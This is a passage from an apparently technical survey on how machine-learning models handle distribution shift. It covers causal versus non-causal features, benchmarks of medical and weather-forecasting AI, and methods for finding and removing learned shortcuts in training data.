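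Medical exams also leave out much of a doctor's work, because they supply all the relevant facts at once. Technology Networks reports that Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a series of clinical cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the information, but they did poorly at the earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests.

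Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has to do those earlier steps itself. In a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

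This is among the best evidence that an AI system can do more than recognise exam questions. A system that has to request each finding cannot simply pick up cues from a complete case description. The journal's cases alone are a weaker test, because the journal prefers unusual diagnoses and a system could learn to expect them. That habit would hurt it on ordinary emergencies, where MAI-DxO still had a large lead. The physicians were generalists, however, and in practice could have sent the hardest cases to a specialist. Simulated patients are also easier to work with than real ones, who forget symptoms, miss appointments and sometimes get worse before a test result comes back.

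## Whether dependable performance requires causal knowledge

Broader training data and longer reasoning have made many learned shortcuts rarer, even though nobody gave the models an explicit account of what causes what. It is therefore unclear whether doing without a causal model, the first design shortcut, limits how dependable a system can become. Theorists have proved that any agent able to cope with a large enough class of changes must have learned the causes at work. But in a large comparison on real data, models that used only the causes of an outcome did worse than models that used all the available information, even in new places. The two results are consistent because they concern changes of different sizes and kinds.

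### Why causes should stay reliable

The case for causal knowledge starts from the idea that a causal mechanism keeps working when its surroundings change. If a chemical damages the liver, it should do so whether exposure is common or rare, and no matter which laboratory tests the patient's blood. A change elsewhere in the system should therefore not alter the probability of an outcome given its direct causes, as long as nothing acts on the outcome itself.

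Suppose the severity of an illness, Y, depends on exposure to a chemical, C, and a blood test, T, measures the severity imperfectly:

$$Y = C + e, \qquad T = Y + n$$

Here e and n are independent random variations with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts that Y equals C, with an average squared error of 1. A model that also uses the test does best by predicting the average of C and T, which halves the error to 0.5.

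At a second hospital, the laboratory's machine reads *a* points too high. The first model does not use the test, so its error is still 1. The second model's error is now 0.5 + *a*²/4. If *a* is 1, this error is 0.75, which is still lower than the first model's. If *a* is 4, it is 4.5, and it grows without limit as *a* increases.

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, stated the general form of this guarantee before testing how useful it is in practice:

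$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

X stands for all the features, and θ for the numbers that define a model. The set 𝒬 contains every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to particular values, however extreme. The formula takes each model's highest average loss over the distributions in 𝒬. The model that uses the true causal relationship minimizes this worst-case loss, which makes it minimax optimal.

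The guarantee holds only if the features include all the direct causes of Y and the new conditions leave the mechanism that produces Y unchanged. It also covers only the worst case, so another model may do better under every change that actually happens.

Developers rarely know the causes in advance, but they may have data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, extends the idea to data such as photographs, where a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. It trains a network to represent each input so that the same final classifier is best in every environment. A representation of grass would fail if some photographs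 of cows came from farms and others from beaches.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot become robust without acquiring causal knowledge. This result goes further than the preceding arguments, which show only that causal knowledge can make a system robust.

The decision task includes environment variables, a decision, and a utility, which is a number that scores the result. The agent is whatever makes the decision, so a classifier counts as an agent. The agent has access to some of the variables and uses them to choose a decision according to a rule called a policy.

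Richens and Everitt represent distribution shifts as local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it at one value, adding a constant to it, or reversing a yes-or-no value. A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions, with known probabilities. The agent is told which intervention or mixture applies but cannot retrain. It would need the same knowledge to cope with an unannounced shift, since that is at least as hard.

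The agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy for the new conditions. If δ is zero under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all decision tasks an observer can work out the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility from only the agent's policies and the utility function. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility, an agent has to know how the utility's direct causes behave, then how the causes of those causes behave, and so on.

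The proof shows how to extract this knowledge. The probabilities below come from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, here applied to a heater and a water pipe. The pipe freezes 70 percent of the time when the heater is off and 10 percent of the time when it is on. The agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether the pipe is frozen. An observer who doesn't know the probabilities can find them as follows:

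1. The observer tells the agent that someone will force the heater off. The agent predicts that the pipe will be frozen.
2. The observer tells it that someone will thaw the pipe. The agent predicts that the pipe will be clear.
3. The observer offers a mixture, in which someone forces the heater off with probability q and otherwise thaws the pipe. Predicting "frozen" now earns 0.7q points on average, and predicting "clear" earns 1 − 0.7q.
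4. The observer tries many values of q and finds that the agent switches its prediction at 5/7, where the two averages are equal. For an unknown freezing probability p, the switch happens at q = 1/(2p), so p must be 0.7.
5. The observer repeats the procedure with the heater forced on, this time mixed with someone freezing the pipe. The agent switches at 5/9, which corresponds to a freezing probability of 0.1.

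The two probabilities differ, so the heater affects the pipe. The observer has learned this without ever seeing either of them.

An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. In this example, the observer's estimate of the 70 percent figure could be anywhere from 0.7/(1 + δ) to 0.7/(1 − δ):

| Regret δ | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
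| 0.01 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 0.02 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 0.10 | 63.6% | 77.8% |

Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret δ is small, the possible error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The model can therefore miss weak causes. If the heater changed the freezing probability only from 70 to 69 percent, a model recovered from an agent with a regret of 0.02 might omit the connection. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

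The theorem helps explain why some kinds of adaptation are impossible without outside knowledge. Handling both label shift and covariate shift requires knowing whether the disease causes the recorded features or the features cause the disease. Records from one hospital, however many, generally fit either direction. The hospital that had to interpret a fall in alarms had the same problem.

### How far the theorem reaches

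The theorem applies only to unmediated decisions, which do not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Labelling a photograph is one example. The theorem does not cover deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient, because admission changes the patient's chance of survival.

A bigger limitation is that the agent must do well under a very large class of shifts, namely all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it cannot observe. Working at ten hospitals is a much weaker requirement, which a diagnostic model could meet with only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much. They also exclude changes that do not fit naturally as interventions, such as selection bias, in which a dataset leaves out some kinds of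 patient.

The theorem implies that the policies of an agent that meets these conditions carry the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent's network contains a readable diagram of causes. It also does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that meets the conditions, since the training data may not be enough to identify the causes.

Later papers have relaxed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as factory robots, and to sequences of decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in a fixed environment, an agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment.

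Richens and Everitt's result requires the agent to have low regret under every shift. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that low average regret over a set of test goals is enough, even if the agent chooses partly at random. When an agent sees only part of its environment, low average regret requires a memory that distinguishes situations with different futures. One-step goals don't require an accurate model, so good performance on short tasks is weak evidence that an agent has one.

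Nayebi also proved that an observer cannot, in general, learn counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who died under one treatment would have survived under another. The observer can still learn the effects of actions, such as the share of patients who would survive under each treatment.

In these earlier theorems, the agent receives an explicit description of its task or conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes that description, so the agent must infer what it needs from its own experience and keep it in memory. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe how an agent that already has a causal model could plan while working out which part of its environment has changed. They prove that an important class of planning methods still applies, but do not test this in experiments.

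### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help under the shifts that ordinary datasets contain. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each dataset into domains, such as different groups of people, so that they could train a model in some domains and test it in others.

The classification of features drew on published research, government sources and consultation with a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A broader "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly influenced the outcome or might both affect it and be affected by it. Anti-causal features were effects of the outcome.

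In one task, the models predicted whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains were groups of different races:

| Features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked in the past |
| Arguably causal | 17 | The four above, plus obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke |
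| All | 25 | |

Obesity is only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models when they moved to a new domain. Models that used arguably causal features did better than those limited to strictly causal features, but not as well as those that used every feature. In tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. This makes sense for diabetes, because its complications are probably a more direct sign of the disease than a person's education.

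Invariant risk minimization and similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt could test these methods on only eight tasks, because the others had too few training domains. Programs that search for causes automatically, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than those the researchers picked.

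Part of the difference is due to how much information each model had. For predicting deaths in hospital, the full set contained 7,491 features and the strictly causal set only 5. A model with five features is unlikely to match one with thousands, whatever their causal role. But the amount of information cannot explain the whole pattern, because 39 of the 40 features in the sepsis task were arguably causal, and leaving out the last one still brought no advantage. In the diabetes task, the accuracies of all the feature sets in the new domains were within about one percentage point of each other.

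Nastl and Hardt doubt that the assumptions behind the minimax guarantee hold for data like these, though they do not dispute the guarantee itself. They argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

### Causal features that were not stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the datasets on which causal features had done worst. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, which is how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changes between domains.

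Many of the features labelled causal had changed the most. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in a task on public health insurance. Many of the non-causal features had hardly changed, so a model that used them gained information at little risk.

A true causal mechanism should not behave like this. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables influenced the results. For instance, place of birth may affect income through schooling, language and local employers, and these effects can differ between regions. The direct causes would then be missing from the data, and the minimax guarantee would not apply.

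They also ran an experiment with artificial data, using this formula:

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

The causal feature is x, and r is a list of features treated as non-causal. The fixed numbers a and b set the strength of each relationship, and s sets the direction of the relationship between r and the outcome. In the training data, s was 1. The model that used every feature did better when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model that used only x did better when s was changed to −1, which reversed that relationship.

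For example, suppose r is a single feature with a variance of 1, b is 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and x and r are independent. The error of the model that uses both features is 1 + (1 − s)², and the error of the causal model is 1 + s². These errors are 1 and 2, respectively, when s is 1, and 5 and 2 when s is −1. The two models are equally good when s is 0.5, so the non-causal relationship can lose up to half its strength before the causal model becomes the better choice.

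This experiment illustrates the theory but does not test how often such reversals happen. The feature r is also non-causal only by stipulation, because the formula computes y partly from r. The analysis of the real datasets is more informative and largely explains why the causal features did poorly, but it gives developers limited practical help. They could measure which features are stable in a new place only after collecting outcomes there, and the experts' causal labels were a poor guide to those measurements.

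### The size and kind of change

The illness example can reconcile the theory with the 16 tests. The table gives the two models' average squared errors after different changes at a new hospital, assuming exposure has mean 0 and variance 1 before any change.

| Change at the new hospital | Model using the cause only | Model using the cause and the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exposure is higher for everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
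| The test reads 1 point too high | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The test reads 2 points too high | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| The test reads 4 points too high | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| A second illness makes everyone 2 points sicker | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| An antidote stops exposure from having any effect | 2.00 | 0.75 |

Discarding the test improves accuracy only when the error in the test exceeds about 1.4 points. Similarly, following the marker on hospital scans helped until its agreement with the diagnosis fell below 85 percent. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also gave the best results in new domains only after a strong shift.

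In the last two rows, the changes affect the illness itself. The causal model does badly because it has no information about the second illness or the antidote. The test still works because it responds to how sick the patient is, whatever the reason. Discarding every non-causal feature would therefore make a diagnostic system less dependable under these changes. A hospital has to consider which changes are likely, how large they could be, and which features they would affect.

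Causal knowledge helps with this even if the final model uses every feature, as in the earlier example of two hospitals whose monitoring equipment needed calibrating.

### Causal methods on real data in 2026

Some papers from 2026 report the successes that Nastl and Hardt asked for, but with qualifications. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gave the best results on 12 public datasets. It searches for features that predict well and consistently across environments, and uses invariant causal prediction only as a weak guide. However, the researchers created the distribution shifts themselves, and the method was still competitive without causal guidance. They compared it with other ways of selecting a fixed number of features, but not with a model that uses all the features, which was the strongest competitor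 in Nastl and Hardt's work.

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) included naturally occurring shifts in its evaluation. Its system estimates which features cause the outcome, then favours those when it combines existing features into new ones. In the best case across 15 public benchmarks, it reduced the loss of performance under a shift by a factor of four compared with a similar system without causal guidance. The system can still use features that it has classified as non-causal.

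Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) used real interventions for a more direct test in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*. They predicted the activity of one gene in human retinal cells from that of nine others. Their training data came from 11,485 unaltered cells and 1,120 cells in which biologists had intervened on one of the nine genes (four of the nine were targeted in all). They tested the predictions on 417 other interventions.

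One study compared ordinary regression, which minimises the average error, with a method that adds a penalty based on the differences between the two training environments. Ordinary regression was better for about 75 percent of the new interventions when trained on all the data, but the penalised method was better for about 77 percent when trained on only 100 cells from each environment. Most of the differences in error were small, though the penalty considerably reduced some of the largest errors.

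This is good evidence that such methods can help on real data, particularly when data are scarce and large errors are harmful. It is weaker evidence for using only causes as predictors. In one of Berarducci and colleagues' simulations, the true causal model gave its two features weights of 1 and 0, while the most stable predictor gave them weights of 0.44 and −0.92. The second feature, an effect of the outcome, helped because the simulated change acted directly on the outcome, as the second illness does in the table.

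### Weather forecasts without physical equations

Weather forecasting is a demanding test because conventional models are built on causal knowledge. They solve physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. A learned model is instead trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, and repeats this step to forecast days ahead. It needs far less computing power than a conventional model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model in its operational service since February 2025.

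Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts dangerous storms, since cyclones occupy only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests learned models on 178 tropical cyclones. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, which together showed where the storm might go. The paper scores the models by how much probability they gave to the storm's actual positions, and compares them with ECMWF's physics-based system.

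| Learned model | Period | Storms compared | Share on which it beat the physics-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | 90% |

FGN's average score in 2025 means it typically gave the storm's actual location about 2.5 times the probability density that the physics-based system did. These scores count only forecasts in which the tracking program found the storm, but the program also found the storm more often in FGN's forecasts.

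Forecasts of cyclone strength were less impressive. FGN and GenCast placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based system but tended to underestimate their speed, especially at shorter range. One likely reason is that both models first learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates the peak winds in cyclones. Further training on ECMWF's more recent analyses did not remove the error. However, the models reproduced how wind speed and air pressure vary together in a cyclone, which suggests they had learned some real physical relationships.

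The success of these models does not show that causal knowledge is unnecessary. The current state of the atmosphere causes the next one, and the laws that connect them do not change, so a learned model predicts effects from causes under a stable mechanism. Under the theory, we would expect good results in these conditions. The models also benefit indirectly from physics, because ERA5 and the analyses that operational forecasts start from both combine observations with a physics-based model.

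Even when the laws governing a system are stable, a model may not have learned how they apply to conditions it has never seen. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, and tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest. The model could not forecast these storms accurately, but its accuracy on global weather was about the same as that of a version trained on all the data, so an average score would not have revealed the failure.

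Another version of the model, whose training data excluded strong cyclones from only one ocean region, did better. It had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The model could generalize from strong storms in one region to those in another, but not from weaker storms to strong ones.

The newer results from Chalumeau and colleagues do not contradict this finding. The 2025 storms in their study were new to the models, but the training data included many strong cyclones. The results show that learned models can forecast rare events well when the training data contains comparable events. A separate comparison, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that physics-based models still performed better when the weather exceeded previous records.

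One possible remedy is to simulate the storms missing from the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, a sign of a more intense storm. They suggest using such simulations for training and emergency planning. The simulated storms would be sound training data only if the weather model that produced them was accurate under conditions nobody has observed.

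## Finding and removing learned shortcuts before release

Unlike weather researchers, most developers cannot simulate the conditions missing from their training data. Before release, they do have a score on an in-distribution test. If that score reliably predicted which model would do best under other conditions, they could pick the top scorer and worry much less about learned shortcuts. Early large comparisons suggested that it often does, but later work found many exceptions that did not show up in the averages those comparisons used.

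### Whether ordinary scores carry over

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from new conditions. After they rescaled the axes to stretch out the values near 0 and 100 percent, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on images from later years, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation. Models usually lost accuracy under the new conditions, but those that were more accurate on familiar data were still more accurate. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

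Tumour detection was an exception. Models that were 95 percent accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

Many researchers took the straight lines as a sign that harmful spurious correlations were rare in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had supported the same view by showing that, across seven datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new conditions, such as invariant risk minimization.

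Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of these benchmarks contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful. In the earlier hospital example, the classifier that followed the marker was more accurate than the one that used only the real sign wherever the marker agreed with more than 85 percent of diagnoses. In a benchmark made up of such hospitals, both classifiers would fall on a rising line and the marker would look harmless.

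Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that when a shift exposes reliance on a spurious correlation, the strong positive relationship between models' accuracy before and after the shift disappears. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed that relationship, which limits what these benchmarks can reveal about shortcuts. They suggest looking for better tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A developer whose new conditions resemble a benchmark's can still use the relationship to choose a model.

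### Subsets where better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the benchmarks for harmful shifts hidden by the averages. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each one got right. A program then searched for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The researchers checked each subset on models not used in the search.

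The clearest case was a task in which models decided whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. The table lists the largest subset for each benchmark on which the correlation was clearly negative, at about −0.3 or below.

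| Out-of-distribution test | Examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
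| Wildlife cameras, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A model can do worse than another on 77 percent of the images and still have higher overall accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80 percent on those images and 95 percent on the rest, while model B scores 82 and 75 percent. A's overall accuracy is 83.5 percent and B's is 80.4 percent, because A's 20-point lead on the smaller part outweighs its 2-point deficit on the larger one.

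A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so its results need checking. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the search had not simply collected difficult cases. The X-ray subset also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how many had support devices such as tubes.

But the search does not identify the cue. A consistent difference in labelling between hospitals could produce the same pattern, because the models that had best learned the old hospitals' labelling habits would be marked wrong most often. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training hundreds or thousands of models.

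General-purpose models that connect images and text did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not count this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on neither part of the data or, since many of the datasets are public, on both.

### Testing each group separately

A simpler check is to label the groups in the test data and calculate accuracy for each. The lowest figure is called worst-group accuracy. Suppose 95 percent of cases are common and 5 percent are rare, and a model is right on 98 percent of the common cases and 40 percent of the rare ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is 40 percent. The table compares two possible improvements.

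| Model | Common cases | Rare cases | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 40% | 95.10% | 40% |
| Slightly better on common cases | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 40% |
| Much better on rare cases | 98% | 55% | 95.85% | 55% |

A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the second model, which still fails in most rare cases.

Accuracy on small groups is hard to measure precisely. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 rare ones, and an observed accuracy of 40 percent on those 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 26 to 54 percent.

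Failures are harder to find when they affect a group that nobody has labelled, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. For example, a model can detect cancer well on average while consistently missing a rare, aggressive subtype. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), standard industry leaderboards rarely report results by group. A 2026 review of commercial AI for radiology, covered in Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, found the published results for demographic groups inadequate for estimating bias.

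### Auditing the data before training

Developers can also look for likely shortcuts before training. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool for this, G-AUDIT, which also produced the earlier finding about doctors' specialties in health records. It needs a labeled dataset that also records other attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each attribute on two measures.

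**Utility** is how much the attribute reveals about the label. If A is the attribute and Y the label, the tool starts from their mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool then adjusts the result for chance, so that 0 means the attribute does not help predict the label and 1 means it determines the label.

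**Detectability** is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute can look detectable when the network is actually recognising the disease. To prevent this, the tool trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. The results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
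|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A network could partly detect skin colour, but skin colour did not help predict cancer in this collection. Year, height and width posed the greatest risk of being used as shortcuts. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have inferred the original height and width from some other trace, probably of the camera or clinic.

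Even a cue with a utility of 0.05 can do harm. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, linked to the label at about that strength, and trained a model on them. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the link held. This is a worst case, since real cues are harder to detect and rarely reverse completely.

G-AUDIT can examine only the attributes that someone has recorded. The table did not include rulers or ink marks, although both can mislead skin cancer models. G-AUDIT will also flag a real sign of disease if that sign is in the records, so an expert has to decide which attributes are legitimate evidence. It measures what a model could use as a shortcut, so developers still have to test whether their own model does so.

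### Altering a suspected cue

The most direct test of a model is to change the cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, did this with hospital discharge summaries. For each of 16 diseases where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, whether a summary showed the disease, then changed a single word giving the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7 to 53.5 percent of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for high blood pressure.

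Images are harder to edit. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a method that uses a generative model to redraw a patient's scan with one attribute changed, such as sex. If the diagnosis changes, it may have depended on that attribute, or the generative model may have accidentally altered a sign of the disease.

This kind of test requires somebody to suspect the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that step for programs that classify text. Their main example is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

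1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains the word *never*". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that can run on any example.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are linked to a label, and checks each link again on separate data. In this dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears.
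3. The program checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second one checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label drops, it was using the pattern.

BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached the final test. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six and ignored patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. Auditing the data alone would not have revealed this difference. On a task that involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, the procedure found links in the data but no sign that the classifier used them.

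UNMASK can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as code. It therefore works better for single words and sentence structure than for a doctor's writing style, and it cannot find shortcuts based on scanner noise.

### Mapping what a model uses

Heat maps of the image regions that influence a decision can reveal a cue nobody suspected, such as a watermark. But people have to inspect the maps one at a time and may not recognise the cue when they see it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises this concern.

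*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares models' importance maps across a whole dataset. Checking whether a chest X-ray model uses the patient's sex as a cue requires three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model is probably using sex as a shortcut.

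OSCAR produces a set of correlations and a map of the suspect regions. Because it compares rankings, it can work even when doctors cannot see the cue. But someone has to name the attribute, label it and find enough balanced data to train a comparison model. The evidence is also indirect, since a sign of disease may lie in the same region as a sign of sex.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test that needs no list of suspects, only a trained model and data from at least three sites. For each feature, it replaces the values at one site with values from a reference site and measures how much the model's output changes. After repeating this for every site, it calculates:

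$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the change across sites}}{(\text{mean change})^2}$$

If a feature is a genuine cause and its values have the same distribution at every site, the change is the same at every site and the ratio is zero. The ratio is positive if a machine's settings shift the feature by different amounts at different sites.

The test relies heavily on the assumption that only spurious features differ between sites. If one hospital has older patients, the test can flag age as spurious even where age is a real cause. It can also miss a cue that shifts by equal amounts in opposite directions at two sites. The ratio can point to suspicious features, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on them. In a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out of the ratio, so a feature the model barely uses gets the same score as one it depends on.

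### Three ways to remove a shortcut

Once developers know the cue, they can divide the training data into groups by label and cue. In the hospital example, where half of the 10,000 patients are sick, the groups are:

| Group | Patients | Accuracy if the model follows the marker | Accuracy if it uses only the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, marker | 4,750 | 100% | 85% |
| Sick, no marker | 250 | 0% | 85% |
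| Healthy, no marker | 4,750 | 100% | 85% |
| Healthy, marker | 250 | 0% | 85% |
| **All patients** | 10,000 | 95% | 85% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 500 patients with a misleading marker have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g\in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

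G is the set of groups, and P_g is the distribution of cases in group g. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Any positive weight on the marker raises the loss for the two small groups, and any negative weight raises it for the two large ones. The best solution therefore gives the marker a weight of 0 and leaves the sign's weight at 1.73. This classifier uses only the sign, so it is equally accurate at both hospitals.

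Retraining only the last layer of a network takes less computation than retraining all of it. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach a decision. In a method called deep feature reweighting, developers keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain the last one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Here they could use 250 patients from each of the four groups. Among these 1,000 patients, the marker agrees with the diagnosis exactly half of the time, so it carries no information, and the new weights are again 1.73 for the sign and 0 for the marker. The method works only if the earlier layers already detect the real sign, and the marker may have kept them from learning it.

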